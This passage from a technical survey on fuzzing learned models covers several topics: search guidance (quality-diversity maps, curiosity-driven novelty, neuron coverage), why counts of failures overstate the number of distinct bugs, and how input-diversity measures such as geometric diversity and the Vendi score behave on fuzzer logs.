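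*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a classifier of handwritten digits. One of its maps used two features, the boldness of the strokes and how broken up they were. The score was the model's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. A score of 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 is a near miss, and 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 is a misclassification, so the fuzzer looks for low scores. It picks its next parent at random from the occupied cells, regardless of their scores. The finished map shows, for example, whether the model has trouble only with thin, broken strokes or with bold ones too.

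Someone has to choose the features, which can be hard in new domains. Zohdinasab et al. asked people to label digits by eye and then looked for measurements that matched the labels. Their measures of discontinuity and boldness had correlations of 0.90 and 0.67 with the human ratings. The correlation for smoothness was only 0.05, so a map built on that measure would have shown differences that people don't see. He et al. left DeepHyperion out of their own comparison because they had no suitable features for their environments and lacked the expertise to design them.

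*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards and penalties. The fuzzer varies the starting situation in a simulator, and the features describe how the agent then behaves. A pass or fail result doesn't measure how close a successful run came to failing, so the fuzzer scores each run by its total reward and searches for low scores. It also stores the failure rule's result for each run, and the tester filters the archive by that result at the end.

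A run that goes well until a late crash may earn more reward than a slow but safe run in the same cell. The safe run would then replace the crash in the archive, so it is sensible to log every failure separately as well. Mazouni and colleagues also consider novelty search, an older, related method that ignores the score and looks only for new behaviour.

An archive also works best when the same input always gives the same result. With a random system, one lucky or unlucky run could decide which test the archive keeps in a cell. Mazouni and colleagues avoid this by fixing the simulator's randomness. Where that isn't possible, the fuzzer has to run each candidate several times before comparing it with the stored test.

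### Curiosity-driven search

CureFuzz, a fuzzer by He and colleagues, measures novelty without a grid. It tests agents that make long sequences of decisions, such as driving systems. It uses two small neural networks that are separate from the model under test, so the method remains black-box.

The first network, *T*, has random weights that never change. The second, *P*, learns to reproduce *T*'s outputs. For each state *s* of the simulated world, such as the positions and angles of all the vehicles, the fuzzer computes the prediction error

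*E*(*s*) = ‖*T*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)‖².

It then trains *P* a little further on that state. *T*'s outputs serve only as targets for *P* to learn. *P* becomes accurate on the kinds of state that the fuzzer has visited often and stays inaccurate elsewhere, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar state. The novelty of a run is the average error over its states.

Novelty is one of three terms in the score that decides which seed to mutate next:

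energy = e^(−*αr*) + e^(*βi*) + *γd*.

Here *r* is the agent's total reward, *i* is the novelty and *d* is the sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the fuzzer changes the starting state very slightly, runs the simulation again and measures how far apart the two final states are. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the balance between the terms. Low reward, high novelty and high sensitivity all raise a seed's energy, and the fuzzer chooses each seed with probability proportional to its energy.

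Because of the exponentials, changing a constant can shift this balance sharply. With all three constants at 1, a seed with reward 0, novelty 0.1 and sensitivity 0.2 has an energy of about 2.3. A second seed with the same sensitivity, a much better reward of 2 and a novelty of 1.5 has an energy of about 4.8, so the fuzzer is about twice as likely to choose it as the first. Doubling *β* would make the second seed more than eight times as likely to be chosen as the first.

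If a run ends in a crash, CureFuzz saves the crash to its results and doesn't mutate it further. Otherwise, it keeps the new starting state as a seed if the state's novelty exceeds a threshold or if the agent earned less reward from it than from the parent seed.

Prediction error avoids the huge joint grids and the need for hand-chosen features, but it is harder to interpret. A tester can read an empty cell as "no test has yet used thin, broken strokes", whereas a high prediction error shows only that the state differed from earlier ones, not how.

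### Unguided testing and neuron coverage

Downing and colleagues compare their signals with four simpler strategies. One mutates only the starting images, so every test image is a single mutation away from an ordinary picture. Another adds every mutant to the seeds, which lets the images drift far from the originals but doesn't favor new outputs. A third feeds the encoder random images, which works for testing safety limits but would not work for testing labels. The last keeps mutating whichever seed has produced the most violations, which quickly produces near-duplicates.

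Neuron coverage is the best-known guided alternative, but it needs access to the network's internals. The original version is the share of neurons whose activation has passed a threshold on at least one test. A finer version divides each neuron's activation range into *K* bins, as VO-KMOC does with outputs. To compute either, the tester has to run the model in their own software and intercept the values between layers. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this with hooks, functions that the PyTorch library calls as data passes through each layer.

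| Guidance | What the fuzzer reads from each run | What the tester has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing beyond the failure rule | seeds and mutations |
| VO-KMOC | every output value | images for profiling |
| VO-KMVP | output quantities divided by their limits | safety limits and a range for the bins |
| Co-domain coverage | predicted class and its probability | number of bins |
| Quality-diversity | a few features and a score | features that people can interpret |
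| CureFuzz | simulator states and total reward | weights and a novelty threshold |
| Neuron coverage | activations inside the network | full access to the model |

The number of cells in neuron coverage also depends on network size. The models Xie and colleagues tested had between 52 and 94,059 neurons. A larger network can therefore need far more bookkeeping even if it returns the same ten class scores, whereas the size of an output grid stays the same.

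Any kind of guidance can also misdirect the search. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) argues that random mutation wastes queries on changes that don't matter to the model's decision, but that coverage guidance may keep returning to dominant activation patterns and finding similar failures. Output signals don't rely on activation patterns, but they have a similar problem, because small, harmless changes in amplitude can keep producing new cells for a long time in an encoder with 675 outputs.

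### The cost of guidance

Computing a signal to guide the search leaves less time for testing. If one run of the model takes *t* seconds and the signal takes another *u*, a guided fuzzer completes *t*/(*t* + *u*) as many tests as an unguided one in the same period. To find more failures in that time, it has to find more than 1 + *u*/*t* times as many per test. For an encoder that runs in 5 milliseconds, a guided fuzzer whose signal also takes 5 milliseconds has to find twice as many failures per test to match an unguided one. For a driving simulation that lasts a minute, the same signal barely reduces the number of tests.

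Vekariya and colleagues measured how much computing time this can take. They ran fuzzers with seven different signals on the same computer, for up to 15,000 iterations each. For a classifier with 100 classes, simple neuron coverage took 2,406 minutes. The binned version, with 1,500 bins per neuron, took 9,354 minutes, or about six and a half days. The fastest signal, which measures how far an image's values in the network's last layer lie from the average for its class, took 126 minutes. It would have allowed about 74 times as many iterations in the time the binned version took. The fuzzer using this signal also reached more of the neuron bins (79.8%) than the fuzzer guided by bin coverage (75.8%).

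Vekariya and colleagues call this signal grey-box. However, the last layer of their networks outputs the raw class scores, so a tester who receives those scores and has some labelled training images could compute the signal without seeing inside the network.

Analysis time also varies between black-box methods. MDPFuzz, an earlier fuzzer for decision-making agents, measures novelty by fitting a statistical model to the states it has encountered. In the driving simulator, with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, MDPFuzz took 0.855 seconds of analysis per iteration, compared with 0.008 seconds for CureFuzz. In the game with cooperating agents, the times were closer, at 0.033 seconds for MDPFuzz and 0.006 seconds for CureFuzz.

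Comparing fuzzers after an equal number of tests hides all of this, so Downing and colleagues gave each strategy the same running time, which meant fewer tests for the slower signals. That comparison is right when computing time is the scarce resource. When the tester pays for each query to an online service, the number of queries matters more, and a slow signal may be worthwhile if it reduces that number. CureFuzz's sensitivity measure would be expensive in that setting because it requires running the system an additional time for every seed it scores.

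## Why the number of failures misleads

The number of failures is the easiest result to report from a fuzzing run, but it is also easy to inflate. When one input fails, many similar inputs usually fail too, and a fuzzer works by producing similar inputs.

### How one fault fills a log

The electrode whose pulse needs 24 milliseconds in a 20-millisecond cycle exceeds its limit by 4 milliseconds. Suppose that changing the photograph's brightness by one percentage point changes the pulse length by at most 0.1 milliseconds and leaves the frequency alone (these figures are invented). The brightness then has to change by at least 40 points before the pulse can fit. Every smaller change gives another failure, so a fuzzer that moves in steps of a hundredth of a point can record nearly 4,000 failures in one direction. In general, if an output exceeds its limit by *m*, and a change of one unit in the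 input moves the output by at most *L*, then every input closer than *m*/*L* to the original also fails. The worst violations therefore tend to have the most near-duplicates. The same is largely true of wrong labels, although a small change can easily flip the label back if the classifier's top two scores were almost equal.

A fuzzer finds failures quickly when it mutates inputs that have already failed. If 1% of the mutations of ordinary photographs break a limit, 1,000 tests on ordinary photographs yield about 10 failures. If 90% of the mutations of a failing photograph also fail, 1,000 tests on that photograph yield about 900, probably all from one fault. A fuzzer therefore raises its total fastest if it stops exploring, as one of Downing and colleagues' baselines does.

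AFL has a mode that starts from one crashing input and looks for other ways to reach a similar crash. Kallingal Joshy and Le (2022), in *FuzzerAid*, ran this mode for two hours on each of 15 known bugs. Some bugs yielded more than 2,000 crashing inputs and others fewer than 100. Only 28 of the thousands of crashes came from bugs outside the known set.

### Counting the real bugs

In ordinary software, testers can check how many bugs caused a set of failures. If an input stops crashing a program once a developer fixes a particular bug, that bug caused the crash. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, applied this test to cxxfilt, a small program that makes the encoded names in compiled C++ code readable. They fuzzed an old version in 24-hour trials with AFL and a variant called AFLFast, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They built 812 versions of the program from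 its later history and ran every input on every version. They read each change that had stopped a crash to make sure it fixed only one bug, and split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes. Nine bugs accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

AFL had already filtered these inputs for duplicates. It compares the branches of code that each crashing input runs, known as the input's coverage profile, and counts a crash as unique if it takes a branch that no earlier crash took or skips one that all earlier crashes took. The nine bugs accounted for 57,044 "unique" crashes under that rule, an average of more than 6,300 per bug.

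The usual alternative is a stack hash. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions in progress, each called by the next one down. The tester treats crashes as duplicates if the top few function names match. Using three names, Klees and colleagues got 595 groups, an average of 66 per bug. The error varied widely between bugs. All 568 inputs from one bug had the same hash, while the 31,103 inputs from another had 362 different hashes.

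Grouping failures by coverage profile or by stack hash overcounts bugs. If a program checks whether its input begins with "a" and then calls the same faulty function either way, one bug has two coverage profiles. If two functions can both lead to the faulty one, a stack hash long enough to include them splits the bug's failures into two groups.

Stack hashes can also undercount bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software inside devices, describes two separate bugs that overwrite the same variable. Both crash the program at the same place, when it next uses that variable, so a stack hash counts them as one. In cxxfilt, about 16% of the hashes were shared by more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, each with a hash that other bugs also produced, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have discarded both and missed the bug.

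Three of the nine cxxfilt bugs accounted for 98% of the crashing inputs. Every trial found those three, but no trial found all nine. The total number of crashes therefore mostly measures how often the fuzzer hit the easiest bugs, and going from 100 crashes to 101 may matter more than going from 101 to 10,000.

Counting crashes can also make one fuzzer look better than another when the evidence is weak. In cxxfilt, AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per trial, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) found that MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust memory, produced significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL in three programs but found only three bugs, while AFL found four. They also found six entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities,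 that all referred to one bug.

### Better ways to remove duplicates

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) replaced exact matching with a measure of similarity. For each crashing input, the tool collects three texts: the full call stack, a shorter version without the functions' arguments, and a report from AddressSanitizer, a program that detects memory errors. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The tool scales the three embeddings to equal length and adds them, so features present in several of the texts count for more. It then groups the results with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions without needing the number of groups in advance.

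The grouping still depends on how close two crashes must be to be grouped together. The tool tries many distance thresholds, keeps the groupings that score well on separation and stability, and picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues accept the risk of merging two bugs because the overlooked one will probably reappear after a developer fixes the other.

They tested it on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. The table compares it with Crashwalk, which hashes call stacks, and with two methods that use much more detailed records of each run. Purity is the share of inputs that belong to the most common bug in their group, so it falls when a method puts different bugs in the same group. Inverse purity is the share of inputs that are in the largest group for their bug, so it falls when a method splits a bug across groups. Both are averages over the programs,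 and the group counts are totals.

| Method | Groups (50 bugs) | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |

Igor's groups are much worse than GPTrace's, but its total is closer to 50 because the errors from splitting some bugs and merging others partly cancel out. GPTrace's total can mislead too. In one program, it made six groups for six bugs, but put 15% of the inputs in a group made up mostly of another bug's inputs.

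A tester also can't correct a stack-hash count by dividing it by a typical factor, because the error varies too much between programs. Crashwalk made one group for the single bug in one program and 121 for the single bug in another. In a third program, with eight bugs, it made 825 groups. GPTrace also did badly on that program, with 22 groups and 83% purity, because crashes from different bugs had left nearly identical records. All 14 programs are well known, so the training data for GPTrace's language model probably included text about them, and the method may do less well on private code.

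*PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs bugs automatically, uses a version of Klees and colleagues' test that doesn't require years of program history. It reruns each new crashing input on the program with the patches PatchIsland made earlier, and drops the input as a duplicate if one of them prevents the crash. This works only if the patches fix causes rather than symptoms.

Neither approach is easy to apply to a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input and has no faulty lines to patch. Retraining is a poor substitute for a patch in this test because it changes many weights at once, so a failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to its cause. Testers of learned models therefore usually have no list of true faults to check their groups of failures against.

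### What "unique" can mean

Many reports give the number of unique failures, which sounds as if someone has dealt with the duplicates. The word settles little unless the report also says what has to differ. Kallingal Joshy and Le applied several definitions to the same 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs:

| What makes a crash unique | Count |
|---|---|
| It belongs to the smallest set that still covers all the recorded branches (AFL's tool) | 1,276 |
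| The top five functions on the call stack | 159 |
| Call stack, crash location and code coverage together (Honggfuzz) | 109 |
| The top function only | 40 |
| The statements needed to reproduce the crash (their own method) | 17 |

The shorter lists can miss bugs. One of the 15 bugs, which caused 67 crashes, was missing from the results under both rules that used only function names.

The definition is hard to settle because a bug itself has no single formal definition, as Hazimeh (2024) points out in *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)*. The developers of AFL++, the successor to AFL, changed the label "unique crashes" on its display to "saved crashes" to be more precise. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, counts distinct combinations of an error type and up to three function names, and acknowledges that one defect may be counted several times.

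"Unique" has at least as wide a range of meanings for learned models. Suppose a driving agent brakes too late behind a stopped lorry. A fuzzer places the lorry at 200 distances, from 10.00 to 11.99 metres in one-centimetre steps, and runs each one twice with different random traffic. The agent crashes all 400 times. A tester could report 400 unique crashes by counting trajectories (the full sequence of positions during a run), 200 by counting starting distances, or 2 by rounding those distances down to whole metres. The crashes probably all have the same cause, so counting by cause would give one.

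Downing and colleagues report numbers of unique violations without defining the term. Their algorithm stores the violating images as a set, which excludes only exact copies. If that is what "unique" means, two photographs that differ in a single pixel count as two unique violations, and the thousands of variants of the impossible pulse would each be counted separately too.

### When a count is valid

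A count is the right measure when the tester draws inputs independently from real use. If *k* of *n* inputs fail, *p* = *k*/*n* estimates the failure rate users will experience, with a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose a tester picks 10,000 camera frames at random from the daily lives of many implant users, and 30 of them make the encoder exceed a limit. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.4%.

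Repeats in such a sample are useful because they show how common each kind of failure is. If 27 of the 30 frames show bright windows, then bright windows cause about nine-tenths of the failures that users would meet, and a developer should start with them. Deleting 26 of those frames as near-duplicates would hide this. The draws must be independent, though, because thirty consecutive frames of one window, filmed in a single second, give little more information than one frame.

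A fuzzer's inputs don't come from real use, and in a guided search each one depends on the results of earlier tests. Suppose bright windows trigger one fault in 1 of every 100 real images, and striped shirts trigger another in 1 of every 100,000. If the fuzzer happens to find a striped shirt early and keeps its mutants as seeds, the log may contain 900 shirt failures and 100 window failures. The shirt fault then looks nine times as common as the window fault, though it is 1,000 times rarer in real use. Dividing failures by tests doesn't help, since that gives the success rate of the search. In principle, a tester could weight each input by how likely it is in real use and how likely the fuzzer was to produce it, but both probabilities are very hard to estimate for a mutated photograph.

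In an unguided test, if the tester picks photographs at random from real use and rotates each one once by a random angle of up to ten degrees, the share that fails is a sound estimate of the failure rate for photographs rotated in this way. That rate may be worth knowing if users often tilt their heads. The estimate is no longer valid once the fuzzer chooses seeds by their results.

Suppose the same guided fuzzer runs 50,000 tests on each of two encoders and records 1,000 failures for each. Encoder A has one fault, and all 1,000 of its failures are variants of one impossible pulse. Encoder B has 40 faults with 25 failures each, spread across different electrodes and limits. Fixing one fault would remove every failure in A's log but leave 975 in B's. Yet both encoders have the same failure count and the same failure rate of 2%. The tester has to compare the failures with one another to tell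 the encoders apart.

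## Measuring how different the failing inputs are

Suppose encoder A's failing images are all variants of one photograph, while each of encoder B's 40 faults shows up in a different scene. A person looking through the two logs would easily notice the difference, but a program needs a measure of input diversity, which is how much the failing inputs differ from one another. The usual measures turn each image into numbers, compare the numbers, and reduce the comparison to a single score. These measures differ most in how they treat copies, which matters a lot when a fuzzer has produced the images.

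### From images to feature vectors

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes many pixel values but not its content. Testers therefore usually run each image through a separate pretrained network and record the activations of one layer, a list of numbers called the image's feature vector. The method is still black-box, because it uses nothing from inside the model under test.

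Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and Downing and colleagues later did the same. Reading the values just after the last convolutional layer gives 512 features per image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues stack the vectors into a matrix, with one row for each image and one column for each feature. They then rescale every column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

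*v*′ = (*v* − min) / (max − min).

This rescaling stops features with large values from dominating the score, but it can badly distort the score for a fuzzer's log. As written, the formula uses the lowest and highest values in the set being scored. If a feature varies only between 0.500 and 0.501 across a thousand near-duplicates, rescaling stretches those values to span 0 to 1, and the near-duplicates appear as varied as unrelated photographs. The tester should take the minimum and maximum from a fixed reference set, such as the combined failures of all the fuzzers in the comparison.

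The choice of network determines which differences count. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared raw pixels with features from Inception, another network trained on ImageNet. On pictures of cats, the main Inception features corresponded to particular breeds, while the main pixel differences were in lightness and colour. In a collection of small photographs sorted into 100 categories, "cockroach" was among the least varied when measured by pixels, because many of its pictures share bright areas such as white backgrounds.

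VGG-16 was trained to name objects, a task for which brightness is mostly irrelevant, but brightness may determine how much current a prosthesis encoder delivers. A dim and a bright version of the same street scene could therefore break different limits and still have nearly the same feature vector. Conversely, a cat and a car in front of the same bright window could have different feature vectors but trigger the same impossible pulse.

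Newer networks may work better. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) uses DINOv2, citing evidence that its features agree with human evaluations of images. For text, Friedman and Dieng compared captions by the words and short phrases they share, so a paraphrase looks like a new sentence.

Before relying on any network's features, the tester can check them by measuring how similar images are to their own mutants and how similar unrelated images are to each other. If the two ranges overlap much, the features can't separate near-duplicates from new failures.

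Failing inputs need validity checks whichever feature network is used to compare them. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can score as highly diverse, so a fuzzer that ruins its images may appear to have found a wide variety of failures.

### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity treats the feature vectors as arrows and measures the volume they span. If *V* is the matrix of feature vectors for a set *S*, then

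*G*(*S*) = det(*V V*ᵀ).

Each entry of *V V*ᵀ is the inner product of two feature vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with an angle *θ* between them, the diagonal entries are 1 and the other two are cos *θ*, so

*G* = 1 − cos² *θ* = sin² *θ*.

The determinant is 1 at 90 degrees but only about 0.0076 at 5 degrees, because the two vectors then form a very thin parallelogram. In general, *G* is the square of the parallelogram's area, or of the corresponding volume when there are more than two vectors.

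The determinant depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling the length of one vector multiplies the determinant by four, so images that activate many features strongly can score as more diverse even if their vectors point in much the same direction. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this effect.

Because the determinant is a product, it can be too large or too small to store. A set of 200 vectors at right angles, each with a squared length of 100, has a determinant of 10⁴⁰⁰, while the largest number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about 10³⁰⁸. Sets of similar unit vectors have determinants too close to zero to store. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore use the logarithm, which for 10⁴⁰⁰ is about 921. A program has to compute the logarithm directly, because the determinant may overflow before its logarithm can be taken.

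The number of images can't exceed the number of features. With 512 features there are only 512 independent directions, so a set of 513 images always has a determinant of zero. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest using the deepest layer of the feature network that has enough independent features. Changing the layer changes which differences the score measures, so scores from different layers aren't comparable.

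Exact duplicates are a greater problem in fuzzing. Two identical rows make the determinant zero, so 199 varied images plus a copy of one of them score the same as 200 copies of one image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete duplicates, which they define as images with the same feature values, before computing the score. They consider this acceptable because a duplicate adds nothing to a test set. That is reasonable for choosing which images to test, but when the images are a fuzzer's results, the tester also wants to know how many copies there are.

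A third encoder, C, might also have 1,000 failures of 40 kinds, but with 961 copies of one image and a single image of each of the other 39 kinds. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that all images of one kind have the same feature vector, of length 1, and that the vectors of different kinds are perpendicular. Removing duplicates then leaves both B and C with 40 perpendicular vectors and a determinant of 1. A is left with a single vector and also scores 1. The score therefore doesn't show that nearly all of C's failures are copies of one image.

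Exact copies are deleted before scoring, so they don't affect the determinant. But a near-duplicate whose unit vector differs by one degree from the original's stays in the set and multiplies the determinant by 0.0003 or less. A tester who uses geometric diversity should therefore report how many images were deleted, and should probably also delete near-duplicates by a stated threshold.

*DeepGD* (2023) describes a method that searches for sets of test images with high geometric diversity. It reports that these sets were significantly more diverse than those selected by the other black-box methods in the comparison. The comparison also used geometric diversity to measure the sets, so the result shows that the search worked but is little evidence that the measure is a good one.

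### Standard deviation

A cheaper measure asks how far the vectors lie from their average. For *n* images and *m* features, let *v*ᵢⱼ be feature *j* of image *i*, and let *μ*ⱼ be the average of that feature. The standard deviation of the feature is

*σ*ⱼ = √( Σᵢ (*v*ᵢⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² / *n* ),

and the score for the whole set is

STD(*S*) = √( *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*ₘ² ).

The papers by Aghababaeyan and colleagues and by Downing and colleagues both print the formula without the square on (*v*ᵢⱼ − *μ*ⱼ). Anyone who programs the measure from the printed formula will get a score of exactly zero for every set, because the positive and negative differences cancel. The omission is presumably a slip in the text, since both groups report scores that vary.

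This score can be computed even when the set contains duplicates, and there is no limit on the number of images. It also falls when many copies sit at the same point. For example, the standard deviation is 0.50 if half the points lie at 0 and half at 1, but about 0.10 if 99% lie at 0 and the rest at 1.

The score fails when the copies are concentrated at two distant points. The points 0, 0, 1, 1 score 0.50, while the four distinct points 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 score only 0.37. Replacing one 0 in the first set with 1/3 lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.43, even though this adds a distinct point. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A fuzzer that finds two very different failures and copies each 500 times can outscore one that finds 1,000 moderately different failures.

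Average distance between pairs of inputs, another common measure, has the same weakness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points at each corner gave the highest possible average distance, 0.91, while an arrangement that covered the square much better scored 0.71.

### Normalized compression distance

Normalized compression distance does not require a feature network. It compares files using a compression program, which stores repeated content only once, so two similar files should take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones. In theory, the measure uses the length of the shortest program that could produce each object. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so testers use the object's size after ordinary compression instead.

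Write *C*(*x*) for the compressed size of *x*. For two files, the distance is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*),

where *xy* is the two files joined together. Suppose each file compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the joined file compresses to 1,010 bytes, the distance is 0.01 and the files are nearly identical. If it needs 2,000 bytes, the distance is 1.

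The version for a whole set first computes

NCD₁(*S*) = (*C*(*S*) − the smallest *C*(*s*)) / the largest *C*(*S* without *s*),

where *s* runs over the members of the set. The final score is the highest value of NCD₁ for the set or any of its subsets. A set of 100 images has about 10³⁰ subsets, so in practice a program can examine only a few of them.

The formula also becomes less sensitive to shared content as the set grows. Suppose each file compresses to the same size on its own, but half of its content appears in the others, so each extra file adds half its size to the total. Two such files have a distance of 0.5. For 100 of them, the first formula gives 49.5/50, or 0.99, close to the 1.00 it gives for 100 files with nothing in common. For a set this large, the score drops well below 1 only if nearly all the content is repeated.

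### A controlled test of three measures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the three measures on sets of images whose variety they controlled. They drew 20 sets of 100 images, each set from a single class, such as deer. They then replaced half of each set with images from a second class, such as trucks. They kept adding classes in equal shares, up to ten, and computed every score at each step. A good measure should rise with the number of classes.

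Geometric diversity rose at every step on both CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Standard deviation mostly rose too, but it fell slightly when the MNIST sets reached seven classes and when the CIFAR-10 sets went from nine classes to ten.

Compression distance didn't follow the number of classes. Its average stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and measuring a single set of 100 images took about an hour. The group had chosen bzip2 because it gave the best results of several compressors in preliminary checks. Compressing raw digit images instead of feature vectors worked no better. They suspect that the combination of features and compressor caused the problem, and they dropped the measure from the rest of their study. The insensitivity of the formula for large sets probably contributed. The form of the data may have contributed too, because compressors rely on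 exact repeats and the decimals in two similar feature vectors rarely match digit for digit.

The result supports geometric diversity over the other two measures, but the test was easier than measuring the diversity of a fuzzer's failing inputs. VGG-16 learned to distinguish kinds of object, so its features should reflect the addition of a new kind. The sets also consisted of natural images in equal shares, whereas a fuzzer's log might contain 900 rotated copies of one photograph and 100 other pictures.

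A tester can check a diversity score by starting with 200 unrelated failing images, replacing 10% of them with mutants of a single image, then 20%, and so on, and confirming that the score falls each time. Repeating this with mutants of two very different images would expose the weakness of the standard deviation as a measure of diversity.

### The Vendi score

Most readers would find a determinant of 0.0076 hard to interpret. Friedman and Dieng proposed the Vendi score, which expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct items. The idea comes from ecology, where a forest's diversity is often described by its effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common, wholly distinct species that would give the same diversity. The Vendi score applies this to any collection of items, without requiring anyone to sort them into kinds.

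The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones, such as the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The function must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that cosine similarity meets and that prevents negative eigenvalues. The similarities of *n* items form a matrix *K*. If *λ*₁, …, *λ*ₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which always add up to 1, the score is

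Vendi = exp( −Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ ),

where terms with *λ*ᵢ = 0 count as zero.

For two items with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. If *s* = 0.99, they are 0.995 and 0.005, and the score is about 1.03, so the second item adds almost nothing. The score isn't linear in *s*, so two items with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75 rather than 1.5.

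With unit vectors and cosine similarity, the Vendi score and geometric diversity use the same matrix, *K*. Geometric diversity uses the determinant of *K*, which is the product of its eigenvalues. A single zero eigenvalue, which any duplicate produces, therefore makes the determinant zero, but it adds nothing to the Vendi score.

The tester therefore doesn't have to delete duplicates. Ninety copies of one image and ten of a completely different one give non-zero eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38. The table shows the measures for the three encoders and for a fourth, D, which has two completely different failures copied 500 times each. As before, images of the same kind have identical vectors, and images of different kinds have vectors at right angles.

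| Log of 1,000 failures | Geometric diversity, duplicates deleted | Standard deviation | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: two kinds, 500 each | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| B: 40 kinds, 25 each | 1 | 0.99 | 40 |
| C: 40 kinds, one with 961 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.36 |

Geometric diversity can't distinguish the logs in this idealized case. The standard deviation can, but it makes D look almost three-quarters as diverse as B, although D has a twentieth as many kinds of failure. Only the Vendi score gives numbers that a reader can interpret directly.

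In an experiment that involved much the same problem as a fuzzer's log, Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 valid molecules from each. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity because most pairs of its molecules had little in common. But it ranked last by the Vendi score because its output included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

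In another experiment, two image generators both produced all 1,000 kinds of picture in their training data, so counting kinds gave them the same result. Their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the training data. Researchers have mainly used the score for datasets, generated images and text, and molecular simulations. It doesn't appear to have been used yet to test learned models, though the formula allows it.

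### Rare kinds and common kinds

Encoder C's score of 1.36 shows that one failure dominates the log, but the 39 others barely affect the score, even though any of them might reveal a separate fault. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe this as a weakness. In one of their examples, a collection contained four classes with very uneven shares but scored about 3.

They generalize it with a parameter *q*, called the order:

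Vendi_*q* = ( Σ *λ*ᵢ^*q* )^(1/(1 − *q*)).

The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. Raising the order *q* shifts weight from rare kinds to common ones. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

For encoder C, the score is about 29 at order 0.1, 4.9 at order 0.5, and 1.04 at infinite order. A low and a high order are both needed to show that the log contains dozens of kinds of input but that nearly all its inputs are of one kind. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend a similar pairing for image generators, with an order between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplication.

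Low orders can overcount near-copies. Order 0 counts every non-zero eigenvalue, however small, so a thousand slightly different versions of one photograph could count as hundreds of kinds. Order 0.1 has a milder form of the same problem, so a tester who wants to use it should first compute it on a set of mutants of a single image.

### Why sets must be the same size

A diversity score for 200 failures generally can't be compared with a score for 2,000. With geometric diversity, each new vector multiplies the determinant by its squared distance from the space that the earlier vectors span. For unit vectors that factor is at most 1, so the score never rises as the set grows, even if every new image is useful. For longer vectors, the score may rise.

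The Vendi score can't exceed the number of items, and small samples tend to miss some of the variety. A random 200 of encoder B's 1,000 failures would score about 37 on average, not 40. The effect can be much larger with real images. Ospanov and Farnia computed the score for larger and larger samples of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity and DINOv2's 768 features, the score had almost stopped rising by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, in which similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, it was still rising substantially at 20,000. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found that the score kept rising with sample size on every image dataset tested.

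Ospanov and Farnia suggest keeping only the *t* largest eigenvalues and spreading the remaining weight equally among them. The score then converges with a sample size proportional to *t*. The score of order 2 converges without this correction, and in their ImageNet tests it had nearly converged with fewer than 10,000 images under either similarity function.

Standard deviation depends least on the size of the set. Going from 200 random images to 400 raises it by only about 0.1% on average. Size can also have an effect through rescaling if the tester takes the minimum and maximum from the set itself. A larger set usually contains more extreme values, and rescaling to them moves all the other images closer together.

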